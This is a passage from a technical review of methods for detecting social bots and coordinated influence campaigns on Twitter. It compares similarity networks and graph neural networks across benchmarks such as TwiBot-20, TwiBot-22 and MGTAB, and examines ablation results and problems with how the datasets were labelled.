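| Shared behaviour | AUC, earlier threshold | AUC, best threshold | Campaign accounts included |
|---|---|---|---|
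| Reposting within seconds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11–71% |
| Same reposts | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58–94% |
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44–94% |
| Same hashtag sequence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17–82% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32–90% |
| Any of the five | – | – | 84–97% |

The earlier thresholds barely worked. The best ones worked moderately, but Luceri and colleagues chose them using labels, which nobody has for a new campaign. Tactics also differed between campaigns. Networks based on shared links included 94% of the Russian accounts but 44% of the Cuban ones, while networks based on shared reposts included 94% of the Cuban accounts and 59% of the Russian ones.

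Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the five networks by joining two accounts if any of the five did. They also changed what counts as suspicious. A threshold on edges finds accounts that closely resemble at least one other account. The researchers looked for accounts that resemble many others, even weakly, and measured this with eigenvector centrality:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ xⱼ

where j runs over the accounts linked to i and λ is a scaling constant. An account scores highly if its neighbours do. To compute the scores, a program gives every account the same value, replaces each value with the sum of its neighbours' values, rescales, and repeats until the values settle. Switching from edge thresholds to centrality raised precision by 0.42 on average with similar recall. On the merged network, centrality reached an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76.

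A supervised version did better, with a precision of 0.96, an F1 of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.94. It used random walks along the edges to represent each account's position in the merged network as 128 numbers, then trained a random forest on them.

The ordinary accounts used for comparison may have made the task too easy. The researchers had the full history of each campaign account but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary account. In the Chinese data, that comes to about 2,700 tweets per campaign account and 46 per ordinary account. An account with more tweets has more chances to share something with others, so some of the difference in centrality may come from how the researchers collected the data. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Twitter knows how it identified the campaigns, and that the ordinary accounts may differ from the campaign accounts in other ways.

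### Graph neural networks on similarity networks

A similarity network is still a graph, so a GCN can use it in place of a follow graph. *IOHunter* (Minici, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) does this with campaigns from six countries. It merges the same five kinds of similarity and uses cross-attention to combine the average of each account's encoded posts with an encoding of its number of links. A two-layer GCN or GraphSAGE then classifies the accounts.

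The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs. ĥ is class-insensitive homophily. The text-only model is an MLP that uses no edges, and the forest is the random-walk method of Luceri and colleagues. The plain graph network concatenates the two inputs without cross-attention.

| Origin | Campaign accounts | ĥ | Text only | Forest | Plain graph network | IOHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35.7% | 0.53 | 86.2 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
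| Cuba | 2.3% | 0.37 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 85.2 | 98.9 |
| Russia | 38.4% | 0.53 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 92.3 |
| Venezuela | 10.6% | 0.78 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| Iran | 32.2% | 0.81 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| China | 3.3% | 0.41 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 92.9 |

IOHunter scored highest on every dataset. The plain graph network did worse than the text-only model on the Cuban and Chinese data, which have the lowest homophily and the fewest campaign accounts. Its results on those two datasets varied by about 20 points between runs, so some runs probably failed outright. IOHunter beat the text-only model by almost 11 points on average, but that gap does not isolate the value of the edges, because the two models also used different text. The text-only model used each account's five most popular tweets, while IOHunter averaged over the account's posts.

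Minici and colleagues split the accounts at random, so the training and test sets came from the same campaigns. The scores therefore measure how well the model finds the remaining members of a campaign that is already partly known. They also trained the model on five countries and tested it on the sixth, which is closer to detecting a new campaign. Average macro F1 fell from 96 to 79, and the score for China was 58. Adding 0.1% of the held-out country's training data, about six accounts for the UAE and 14 for China, raised the average to 83.

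### Campaigns written by language models

A language model can give every account in a campaign its own wording, which defeats a search for identical text. One response is to look for machine-written text and then check whether it clusters. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (November 2026), Grimme mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several detectors on single messages. RoBERTa, BotRGCN's text encoder, did best. Grouping the detector's results by time, user and topic then clearly recovered the artificial campaigns. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the same method found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity.

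Grouping messages by topic helps because a detector's occasional mistakes are unlikely to concentrate in one group. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written messages, 20 such messages on one topic will produce one false alarm on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 90 million. That calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, but a topic that people discuss in stiff, formal language might trigger the detector repeatedly. Ordinary users also write posts with the help of language models, so a cluster of AI-written posts is not necessarily a campaign.

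Another approach is to compare what accounts talk about over time. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* treats each hashtag used by at least two accounts as a potential narrative. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) tests ways of linking users when there are no obvious signals of coordination, as when a campaign spreads over several platforms and its accounts cannot repost each other. On two Twitter campaigns, one Iranian and one Chinese, a method that models how behaviour changes over time consistently outperformed static methods. Networks that linked accounts by the meaning of their posts needed few labels, but their performance levelled off much lower.

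Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, use no labels. They assume that campaign accounts are a very small share of all users, and search for accounts with unusual combinations of timing and language. Their method beat the alternatives on five datasets. The assumption could fail in a small or heavily targeted discussion where campaign accounts are common.

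### When ordinary people move together

Similarity networks rest on the assumption that genuine users act mostly independently, but many do not. Fans stream and repost on schedule, activists agree on a hashtag, and readers of the same newspaper share the same articles. Pacheco and colleagues note that buttons for sharing a news story can generate identical posts. In the British election data, the strongest coordination came from campaigners with a grievance about tax or pensions, so a platform that suspended the most coordinated accounts would have started with people like them.

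*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that known patterns of coordination can reliably separate campaign activity from ordinary activity, but performance drops when the test includes legitimate communities or new kinds of campaign. Nizzoli and colleagues read the same work more harshly, as evidence that such methods cannot tell authentic from inauthentic coordination.

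A similarity threshold also means little without a baseline for how often accounts match by chance. Suppose 10,000 people each repost five of the same 50 news stories, choosing at random. The chance that any given two share at least four stories, a similarity of at least 0.8, is about one in 9,400. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 5,300 pairs would reach that similarity by chance. If the same people chose from 5,000 stories, there would almost certainly be no such pair, so a similarity of 0.8 would be highly suspicious.

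As a remedy, Pacheco and colleagues suggest repeatedly shuffling the records of who shared what to see how often each similarity arises by chance. This would remove chance matches but not fans or activists, whose similarity is real. To filter those out, researchers need to know how genuine communities behave around the same topics. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the data, matching 26 campaigns with 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time.

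Even with a good baseline, the rarity of campaign accounts remains a problem. If a detector caught 80% of campaign accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 98% of the accounts it flagged in the UAE data would belong to a campaign, because over a third of all accounts there do. If only one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign, that share would fall to 7%.

Defenders of the approach reply that a cluster should be only the start of an investigation. Pacheco and colleagues recommend looking for behaviours that are suspicious in themselves, such as rotating usernames, and for combinations, such as the same hashtags on the same day. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) discusses methods that can help by using timing, linking accounts only if they repeatedly share the same thing within a short interval, such as ten seconds. Readers of the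 same newspaper would seldom do that, though fans waiting for an announcement might.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti, 2021) measures how much propaganda each coordinated community spread in the 2019 British election. This gives evidence of harm that coordination alone cannot provide. However, the approach requires someone to define propaganda, and a detector using that definition could end up penalising one political side.

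*TeleTwin* (2026) proposes a way to check for this. It simulates discussion on Telegram, hides a campaign of AI-run channels among up to 195 ordinary ones, and sets each detector's threshold so that it catches 80% of the campaign. It then measures what share of the ordinary channels on each side of the conflict the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags one side far more often has probably learned to recognise that side's politics.

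### Campaigns that share less

An operator can also make accounts less alike by adding unrelated reposts. Suppose two accounts repost the same four campaign posts, and each adds 16 different obscure posts. If all posts have equal weight, the accounts' similarity falls from 1 to 0.2, the same as for two strangers who share one viral post out of five. Adding popular posts hides the accounts less well. If half of all accounts had reposted each added post, the similarity would still be 0.96 under the rarity weights from the earlier example.

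Several of the methods above partly address this problem. Centrality can pick up accounts that have only a little in common with many others, and combining several behaviours helps when a campaign varies its wording but reuses its links. Pacheco and colleagues chose hashtag sequences because a campaign that paraphrases its messages may still aim them at the same audiences. But a campaign could, in principle, vary its wording, links and hashtags all at once.

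*Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) identifies state-sponsored trolls, who run their accounts by hand, from the sequence of each account's sharing actions and the feedback it gets from others. The method uses no text, so new wording does not affect that sequence. But it classifies each account separately, so it can find a troll without finding the rest of the group.

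## How much accuracy neighbours add on the benchmarks

Researchers can use the labelled benchmarks to test one part of this disagreement directly, by running a detector with and without the links between accounts and comparing the scores. The comparison leaves out methods that search for coordination, because the benchmarks have no labels for it.

The largest test of this kind is in the TwiBot-22 paper. Feng and colleagues re-implemented 35 detectors and ran each one five times on each of nine datasets, skipping datasets that lacked the data a detector needed.

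### Thirty-five detectors

Feng and colleagues conclude that detectors that use the graph are generally the most effective, since the five most accurate on both TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 all do. They report that these five beat the average of all detectors by 13.8% on TwiBot-20 and 8.2% on TwiBot-22. But that average is pulled down by several detectors that did little better than guessing and one that was 30% accurate on TwiBot-22, so the best detectors without links make a fairer comparison.

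| Detector | Uses links | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 F1 | TwiBot-22 accuracy | TwiBot-22 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous graph transformer | yes | 86.9 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 39.6 |
| Relational graph transformer | yes | 86.6 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 42.9 |
| BotRGCN | yes | 85.8 | 87.3 | 79.7 | 57.5 |
| Graph attention network | yes | 83.3 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 55.8 |
| GCN | yes | 77.5 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 54.9 |
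| Random forest, 36 profile and post features | no | 84.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| Forest of Yang and colleagues | no | 81.6 | 84.9 | 75.1 | 36.6 |
| Neural network on profile and description | no | 73.1 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 24.7 |

The gap in accuracy between the best graph network and the best detector that doesn't use links is 2.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 3.2 points on TwiBot-22, in the graph network's favour. On TwiBot-22, the relational graph transformer ties for fifth place with a network that uses only profile data. On cresci-2015, three random forests that don't use links scored between 97.8% and 98.4%, higher than every graph neural network.

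The highest F1 on TwiBot-22, 58.7, came from a detector that doesn't use links between accounts and selects from 62 features of profiles and posts. That score is suspect because the paper reports an accuracy of 97.5% and an F1 of 78.2 for the same detector on cresci-2015, and at that accuracy the F1 for the bot class has to be about 98. The detector's F1 scores were probably calculated some other way.

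### What a useless detector scores on TwiBot-22

Every detector in the table scores below 86% on TwiBot-22, the accuracy of labelling every account in the full dataset human. The test accounts have a different mix of humans and bots, so this doesn't show that the detectors do worse than that baseline would on the same accounts.

A detector's published scores reveal the share of bots among the accounts it was tested on. With b for that share, P for precision and R for recall, the error rate is

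e = b · [ (1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P ]

where the first term counts missed bots and the second counts people wrongly flagged. When Liu and colleagues reran BotRGCN on TwiBot-22, they measured an accuracy of 79.66%, a precision of 74.81% and an F1 of 57.50, which together imply a recall of 46.7%. The bracket is then 0.690 and the error rate is 0.203, so b is about 29.5%. Their scores for a much older detector, which flagged nearly every account, give 29.4%. A third detector, which reads only usernames, fits too. In the original study it had an F1 of 0.5 and an accuracy of 70.6%, as it would if it labelled almost everyone human.

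Labelling every account human would be about 71% accurate on the test accounts, and BotRGCN scores nine points higher. The test accounts contain about twice the expected share of bots, which would almost never happen in a random tenth of a million accounts, although Feng and colleagues describe the split into training, validation and test accounts as random.

The same figure gives a baseline for F1, since flagging every account would score 2b/(1 + b), or about 45. The relational graph transformer, at 42.9, and the heterogeneous one, at 39.6, both score lower, although their accuracy is well above 71%. They flag too few accounts, and a lower cut-off would probably raise their F1 without any change to the network. *CSC* warns that TwiBot-22 results are sensitive to the cut-off, and it chooses such settings using only the validation accounts.

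### The same detectors without their graphs

Detectors differ in many design choices besides their use of the graph. To measure the graph's contribution, Feng and colleagues took six detectors and removed the network information each one used. In BotRGCN and the relational graph transformer, they replaced the graph layers with two ordinary neural-network layers. These two detectors start from the same account features, so their versions without edges are identical.

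| Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy, with → without | TwiBot-22 accuracy, with → without | TwiBot-22 F1, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 85.7 → 82.6 | 79.7 → 75.4 | 57.5 → 41.2 |
| Relational graph transformer | 86.6 → 82.6 | 76.5 → 75.4 | 42.9 → 41.2 |
| Ali Alhosseini and colleagues | 59.9 → 61.8 | 70.7 → 66.9 | 5.7 → 3.5 |
| Classifier that compares an account's followers with other accounts | 74.0 → 72.2 | 73.8 → 73.3 | 32.1 → 32.0 |
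| AdaBoost on profile and posts | 81.9 → 81.4 | 71.3 → 71.5 | 37.1 → 11.3 |
| EvolveBot | 65.8 → 65.1 | 71.1 → 71.0 | 14.1 → 14.0 |

According to the paper's summary, every method got worse on both datasets without links. But in the table, the network of Ali Alhosseini and colleagues gained 1.9 points of accuracy on TwiBot-20 without them. The network's TwiBot-22 score is also unreliable. The main comparison lists an accuracy of 47.7%, with a spread of 8.7 points between runs, and an F1 of 38.1, whereas the ablation lists an accuracy of 70.7% and an F1 of 5.7. A network that labelled nearly everyone human would get scores like those in the ablation.

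The AdaBoost row says nothing about neighbours either, because Feng and colleagues removed only its follower and followed counts.

BotRGCN provides the clearest evidence that links help. Bots make up 29.4% of the test accounts in TwiBot-22, and BotRGCN's scores imply that it found about 47% of them with the graph and 29% without it. Its precision also rose, from about 69% without the graph to 75% with it. Flagging more accounts usually finds more bots but lowers precision, so the improvement in both suggests that the links carried information about the labels. The relational graph transformer found only about 30% of the bots with the same data, so whether the links help depends heavily on the model that uses them.

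### Reasons to distrust a gap of three or four points

An ablation can overstate what the graph adds if the edge-free version is poor. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, carefully tuned an ordinary neural network on seven popular graph datasets, none of them about bots. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, tuning raised its accuracy from a previously published 44.9% to 82.6%, the same as the GCN's. The graph then added little on five of the seven datasets. On Cora, one of the exceptions, the GCN scored 81.3% and the tuned network 69.4%. If Feng and colleagues tuned their edge-free version less thoroughly than BotRGCN itself, the links contribute less than their table shows.

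Results on MGTAB are similar. Without its graph channel, the SAHG detector of Lu and colleagues reached 91.0% accuracy, slightly above the complete BotRGCN's 90.6%. On this benchmark, a good design for the account's own features helped about as much as the whole graph.

The gap could also understate how much neighbours help, because an ablation can only measure the neighbours that a dataset contains, and TwiBot-20 has about one recorded edge per account. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* describes that graph as so sparse that the researchers added edges between accounts two steps apart before training some of their networks.

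Research on fake news suggests when links help. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, studied two standard datasets in which each news story is a small graph of the posts that spread it. They compared five graph networks with a model that averages the same features and ignores the edges. On GossipCop, the larger dataset, the paper's table shows the model without a graph within about one point of four of the networks and about five points behind the best. The paper's text puts the gap to the best network at about two points. The comparison on PolitiFact is inconclusive because the dataset has only 314 stories and the margins of error are four to eleven points. Rewiring the edges at random left accuracy above 90% on GossipCop. Shuffling the features reduced two of the networks to chance accuracy.

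More than three-quarters of the nodes in these graphs are one step from the story, so the graphs are nearly stars, as most neighbourhoods in TwiBot-20 probably are. Karn and Jensen then built artificial graphs in which one class was densely interconnected and the other star-shaped. When the node features separated the classes cleanly, the model without edges did as well as the graph networks. When they corrupted a fifth of the features, or replaced them all with noise, the graph networks did better, by up to 20%. The classes differed in shape by design, so some advantage was guaranteed, but the pattern is plausible for bots too, since links should matter most for accounts whose own data is ambiguous. BotRGCN's results fit this, because it gained more from links on TwiBot-22, where account features work less well, but the relational graph transformer gained more on TwiBot-20.

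### One yes/no question

Accuracy also depends on how a dataset was labelled. Hays and colleagues trained decision trees at most four questions deep on eleven bot benchmarks. On TwiBot-20, asking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave an accuracy of 0.82, an F1 of 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best published accuracy they found, from the relational graph transformer, was only five points higher.

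The rule that counted every verified account as human explains most of this. Feng and colleagues discarded accounts on which the crowdworkers disagreed too much, but did not apply this filter to verified accounts. They also began their search with well-known people, who tend to be verified and to follow one another. If no bot is verified, the scores imply that about 60% of the humans in TwiBot-20 are verified. In TwiBot-22, fewer than 10% of all accounts, including bots, are verified.

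BotRGCN without its graph scored 82.6% on TwiBot-20, about half a point more than checking verification alone. The encoded posts, description and other profile fields therefore added almost nothing to verification, whereas the links added another three points. Some of the gain from links may also come from verification, because an unverified account that several verified accounts follow is probably human in this dataset, and a graph network can learn that. Repeating the ablation on unverified accounts alone would show how much of the gain remains.

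### Other communities and other datasets

A detector that has learned how one dataset was put together should do badly on others. Feng and colleagues tested this within TwiBot-22 by picking out ten communities, each with 5,000 bots and 5,000 people. Five surround the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, CNN, the NeurIPS conference and Lady Gaga. Each of the other five consists of accounts that used a group of similar hashtags. *BSG4Bot* (2024) describes the ten communities as non-overlapping. Feng's team trained each detector on one community, tested it on another, and averaged the accuracy over the pairs.

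BotRGCN generalised best, 3.66 points ahead of the second-placed relational graph transformer. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that network structure helps detectors classify unfamiliar accounts. But in their own results the graph attention network, which also uses network structure, averaged 2.55 points less than LOBO, a random forest that uses about two dozen account features. In the ordinary test, the graph attention network had scored higher than LOBO by 5.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 3.8 on TwiBot-22.

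The ten communities differ in topic and users, but they all come from one crawl over the same weeks and were labelled by the same procedure, so a flaw in the labels would carry over from one community to another.

Hays and colleagues ran a harder test, training and testing on datasets made by different people. They trained random forests on four numbers that nearly every dataset records: followers, accounts followed, posts, and lists that include the account. A forest trained on one dataset usually did no better than guessing on another. When they trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the ten. It was 0.77 to 0.84 on the other three, cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-18, which overlap with other datasets or were collected in similar ways. On TwiBot-20 the forest classified 52% of accounts correctly, fewer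 than a rule that calls every account a bot.

They also found that bots of the same kind differ from one dataset to another. A small decision tree identified which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with 97% accuracy, and a single question separated two collections of purchased fake followers equally well.

These experiments did not include graph networks, and most of the datasets have no links for such networks to use, so the results do not show that BotRGCN would fail in the same way. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, in which graph networks with ordinary features did badly on TwiBot-20 after training on cresci-2015, despite having link data.

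### Labels that graph networks helped to write

TwiBot-22 is too large for people to label, so Feng and colleagues used weak supervision, which combines many unreliable labels into one better label. It went as follows:

1. Seventeen researchers from their group labelled 1,000 randomly chosen accounts, with five people judging each account and the majority deciding.
2. Eight hand-written rules, such as whether an account is verified or uses spam keywords, produced rough labels for the whole dataset.
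3. Seven models trained on 800 of the expert labels produced more. Three used profile features alone, and the other four encoded accounts as BotRGCN does. Of those four, one was an ordinary neural network and the others were a GCN, a graph attention network and an R-GCN.
4. The researchers dropped the 40% of each model's predictions that were least certain.
5. A program called Snorkel estimated how trustworthy each of the 15 sources was and combined them. A final neural network, trained on the result, assigned the published labels.

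The labels matched the experts on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back from training, but most of those accounts are human. Feng and colleagues also scored six detectors on the expert-labelled accounts, and the accuracy, precision and recall of most of the detectors imply that only about 11% of the accounts were bots. If so, calling every account human would have matched the experts about 89% of the time. The uncertainty on 200 accounts is about two points, so the 90.5% is very little evidence of how well the labels identify bots.

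The labels also change a good deal when one source is missing. The full procedure labelled about 127,000 accounts as bots in this experiment. Without the R-GCN it would have labelled about 178,000, and without AdaBoost, one of the profile models, about 81,000.

This procedure seems likely to favour graph networks, though Feng and colleagues do not test this directly. Three of the 15 sources were graph networks, and one of those was an R-GCN using BotRGCN's own features. If a mistake by one of these sources survived into the published label, BotRGCN would be likely to repeat it and be marked correct. The bias could also run the other way, since another source was a random forest on profile features, and the final step may have diluted the influence of all the sources.

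Scores on the experts' labels are a partial check. The table gives F1 on the ordinary test accounts, on the 1,000 accounts above, and on another 500 that other experts judged.

| Detector | Published labels | Experts, 1,000 accounts | Experts, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest of Yang and colleagues | 36.6 | 47.4 | 26.0 |
| Graph attention network | 55.8 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Relational graph transformer | 42.9 | 23.4 | 38.0 |
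| BotRGCN | 57.5 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

The graph attention network led the forest by 19 points on the published labels but had no lead on the first expert set, as expected if the labels favoured it. BotRGCN kept its lead on both sets, which is evidence that its advantage does not come only from the labels. However, its scores on the 1,000 accounts imply that 19% of them were bots, while the other detectors' scores imply 11%, so its row may contain an error.

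People and a verification rule labelled TwiBot-20, without a graph network, and BotRGCN still scored 3.1 points lower there when the links were removed. The TwiBot-22 labels may therefore add to the advantage of graph networks, but they cannot explain all of it.

### Scores since 2022

Four years of new designs have raised the best scores by only a percentage point or two. On TwiBot-20, *RABot* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide changes to the graph before a standard network trains on it. With a relational graph transformer, it reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for the best detector in the 2022 study. On MGTAB, SAHG leads in 2026.

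| Benchmark | Earlier graph network | Later graph network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 86.9% (2022) | 87.9% (RABot, 2026) | 1.0 |
| TwiBot-22 | 79.7% (BotRGCN, 2022) | 81.3% (BotCF, 2025) | 1.6 |
| MGTAB | 90.6% (BotRGCN, rerun in 2026) | 91.5% (SAHG, 2026) | 0.9 |

Adding neighbours improves accuracy on TwiBot-20 by no more than the standard error of a score on that benchmark. RABot's accuracy varied by just 0.12 points between runs, but that variation reflects only retraining on the same data.

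BotCF may not have the best results on TwiBot-22, since *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* attributes those to BotBR, a 2025 detector that also learns from the graph. In October 2026, *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* still used BotRGCN's 2022 scores as the upper reference for graph models.

*LGB* (2024), which combines a language model with a graph network, is an outlier. It reports accuracy gains of about 10% over the best competing models on both TwiBot datasets. That is hard to reconcile with RABot's comparison two years later, in which the strongest earlier detector scored 87.3% on TwiBot-20, too low to reflect a gain of that size.

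The highest comparable accuracy on TwiBot-20 is 89.9%, which a vote of five fine-tuned ChatGPT classifiers reached in 2024. In that study, descriptions of an account's neighbours helped about as much as the graph layers helped BotRGCN.

Scores this close together may be near the limit set by errors in the labels. Feng and colleagues compare the 90.5% agreement on TwiBot-22 with a standard of 80% for the labels of TwiBot-20. If one label in ten is wrong, a detector that classified every account correctly would score only about 90%, and one that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes.

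## Whether linked accounts are of the same kind

Using the links between accounts improves accuracy on the bot benchmarks by a few points at most. It helps much more with some other traits, and this seems to be mainly because linked accounts share those traits far more often.

### Location, hate and stance

People often mention others who live near them. Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2018) used this tendency to predict where Twitter users live in *Semi-supervised User Geolocation via Graph Convolutional Networks*. They divided the map into regions, from 129 in the smallest dataset to 930 in the largest, and trained a GCN to choose a region for each user. The features were the words in a user's posts, weighted by rarity. An edge joined two users if one mentioned the other or both mentioned the same third user. The table gives the share of users that each method placed within 161 km (100 miles)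 of their true location.

| Method | GeoText (9,000 users) | Twitter-US (449,000) | Twitter-World (1.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only method | 38% | 54% | 34% |
| GCN with links but no text | 58% | 53% | 45% |
| GCN with both | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| MLP with both | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| GCN with both, 1% of users labelled | 6% | 41% | 21% |
| MLP with both, 1% of users labelled | 8% | 14% | 8% |

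The GCN beat the best text-only method by 8 to 22 points, a much larger gap than any on the bot benchmarks. The text-only method was a different model that ignored unlabelled users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

With plenty of labels, the MLP in the table made better use of the links than averaging did. It takes a user's words together with the user's row of the normalised adjacency matrix, which lists everyone the user has a link to. It can learn a separate weight for each linked account, so it can pick up, for example, that people who mention a particular local newspaper tend to live in one city. On Twitter-World, with 1.3 million users and 600 hidden units, this takes about 780 million weights. With labels for only 1% of users, the GCN did far better than the MLP on the two larger datasets.

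Rahimi and colleagues also found that extra GCN layers lowered accuracy unless a gate controlled how much of the neighbours' data each layer let in. With gates, the results were best at about four layers.

Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, looked for accounts that endorse hateful content. They collected 100,386 accounts joined by 2.3 million repost links, and crowdworkers labelled 4,972 of the accounts, 544 of them as hateful. Vocabulary was a poor way to identify the hateful accounts, which used words about hate, anger and violence less often than the others did. Reposts distinguished them better, as about 41% of the hateful accounts' reposts were of other accounts labelled hateful, compared with 3% of the reposts by accounts labelled normal.

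GraphSAGE, trained on these links and each account's features, reached an F1 of 67 and an AUC of 0.954. Gradient-boosted decision trees trained on the same features reached 52 and 0.884.

Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, object that the comparison was not like for like because the trees had no network information. This is only partly right, since the trees had no data about each account's neighbours but did have measures of how central the account was in the repost graph, which barely changed their scores. When Ahmed and colleagues compared models on the same accounts, including some with hand-made network features, the graph networks again came first, with an AUC of 0.908.

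They also worried about "guilt by association", in which a detector flags an ordinary user because hateful accounts surround them. Their best model wrongly flagged none of the 136 African-American users in the data. With so few users, a model that wrongly flags 1% of such users would still make no errors about a quarter of the time.

Suspended accounts in the same repost graph are a case closer to bots. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended 668 accounts by January 2018. Only 7.5% of these accounts' reposts were of other suspended accounts, so nearly all their neighbours were of the opposite kind. GraphSAGE still raised the AUC for detecting them from 0.886 to 0.933. Only 0.65% of active accounts' reposts were of suspended accounts, so even an occasional link to a suspended account was strong evidence that an account was itself suspended.

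Stance allows the most direct comparison with bots, because *MGTAB* has both labels for the same 10,199 accounts. Experts marked each account as supporting, opposing or neutral towards Japan's plan to release nuclear wastewater. These are the accuracies for the two tasks, with follow links as the edges:

| Model | Stance | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without edges | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| GCN | 82.4% | 85.8% |
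| BotRGCN | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Relational graph transformer | 87.8% | 92.1% |

The GCN scored about a point higher than the best model without edges on stance detection, but more than four points lower on bot detection. The relational graph transformer scored 6.6 points higher on stance and 2.0 points higher on bots. The models also differ in design, so the edges may not explain all of these differences, but the same links helped more with stance.

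The kind of link also matters for classifying stance. When trained on a tenth of the labels, a GCN was 76.7% accurate with follower edges and 60.8% accurate with edges between accounts that shared a hashtag, probably because both sides of an argument use the same hashtags.

### Whom bots link to

Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman (2018), in *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, reported that bots interact with people more than with one another. They collected tweets about six political events and labelled the accounts with BotOrNot, an earlier name for Botometer, counting any account with a score above 0.5 as a bot. For each account, they divided the number of times it had reposted humans by the number of different humans it had reposted, and did the same for the bots it had reposted. Most of the averages of these ratios are below 1, so an account that never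 reposted a bot must have counted as zero.

| Event | Bots reposting humans | Bots reposting bots | Humans reposting humans | Humans reposting bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2015 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| US presidential debate, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Macron leaks, 2017 | 1.26 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| Hungarian election, 2018 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
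| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The bots and the humans both mostly reposted humans, which the researchers describe as heterophily in the bots and homophily in the humans. But humans are the large majority, so almost any account will mostly repost humans. The bots reposted humans at about the same rate as the humans did. In all six events they also reposted bots 1.2 to 3.4 times as much as the humans did, so they had a mild relative preference for other bots.

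In *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, a longer version of the study, Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) describe the BotOrNot labels as noisy but good enough to show general patterns. They also labelled about 300 accounts per event by hand, and around 10% of those were bots.

Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman built a detector on their finding. It has no account features, only the repost graph. Each repost has a cost that depends on the labels of the two accounts:

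- 0.4 if a bot reposts a human;
- 0.6 if a human reposts a human;
- 0.8 if a bot reposts a bot;
- 1 if a human reposts a bot.

The detector multiplies each penalty by a weight, which is larger when the reposts are frequent and the two accounts are very active or very popular. It then chooses the labels with the lowest total. On five of the six events its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for BotOrNot. On the 2015 Black Lives Matter data its AUC was 0.67, lower than BotOrNot's 0.73.

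With these costs, however, an account's label does not depend on its neighbours' labels. Every cost equals 0.6, minus 0.2 if the account doing the reposting is a bot, plus 0.4 if the account it reposts is a bot. The total therefore splits into a separate sum for each account, and an account counts as a bot whenever its weighted reposts of others are more than twice the weighted reposts it receives. The detector's success shows that bots repost a lot and rarely get reposted, which is useful but hardly evidence that they seek out humans. The test may also have been easy, because the researchers added one or two thousand verified accounts per event as known humans, and verified accounts tend to attract reposts.

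Follow links give a similar result. In *BotSCL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how often accounts in TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 link to others of the same class, counting only links between labelled accounts. In TwiBot-22, 17% of the bots' follower links and 6% of their following links lead to other bots. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of bots, but also take it as a sign that bots actively seek out people.

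A fairer comparison is with how often everyone else's links lead to bots, which can be calculated from the reported figures for humans. The table makes this comparison and adds the two classes from the hate study.

| Class and type of link | Links from this class that lead to it | Links from the other class that lead to it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful accounts, reposts | 41.5% | 2.9% | 14.5 |
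| Suspended accounts, reposts | 7.5% | 0.65% | 11.5 |
| Bots in TwiBot-20, follower | 29.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 |
| Bots in TwiBot-20, following | 75.3% | 66.4% | 1.1 |
| Bots in TwiBot-22, follower | 16.6% | 12.0% | 1.4 |
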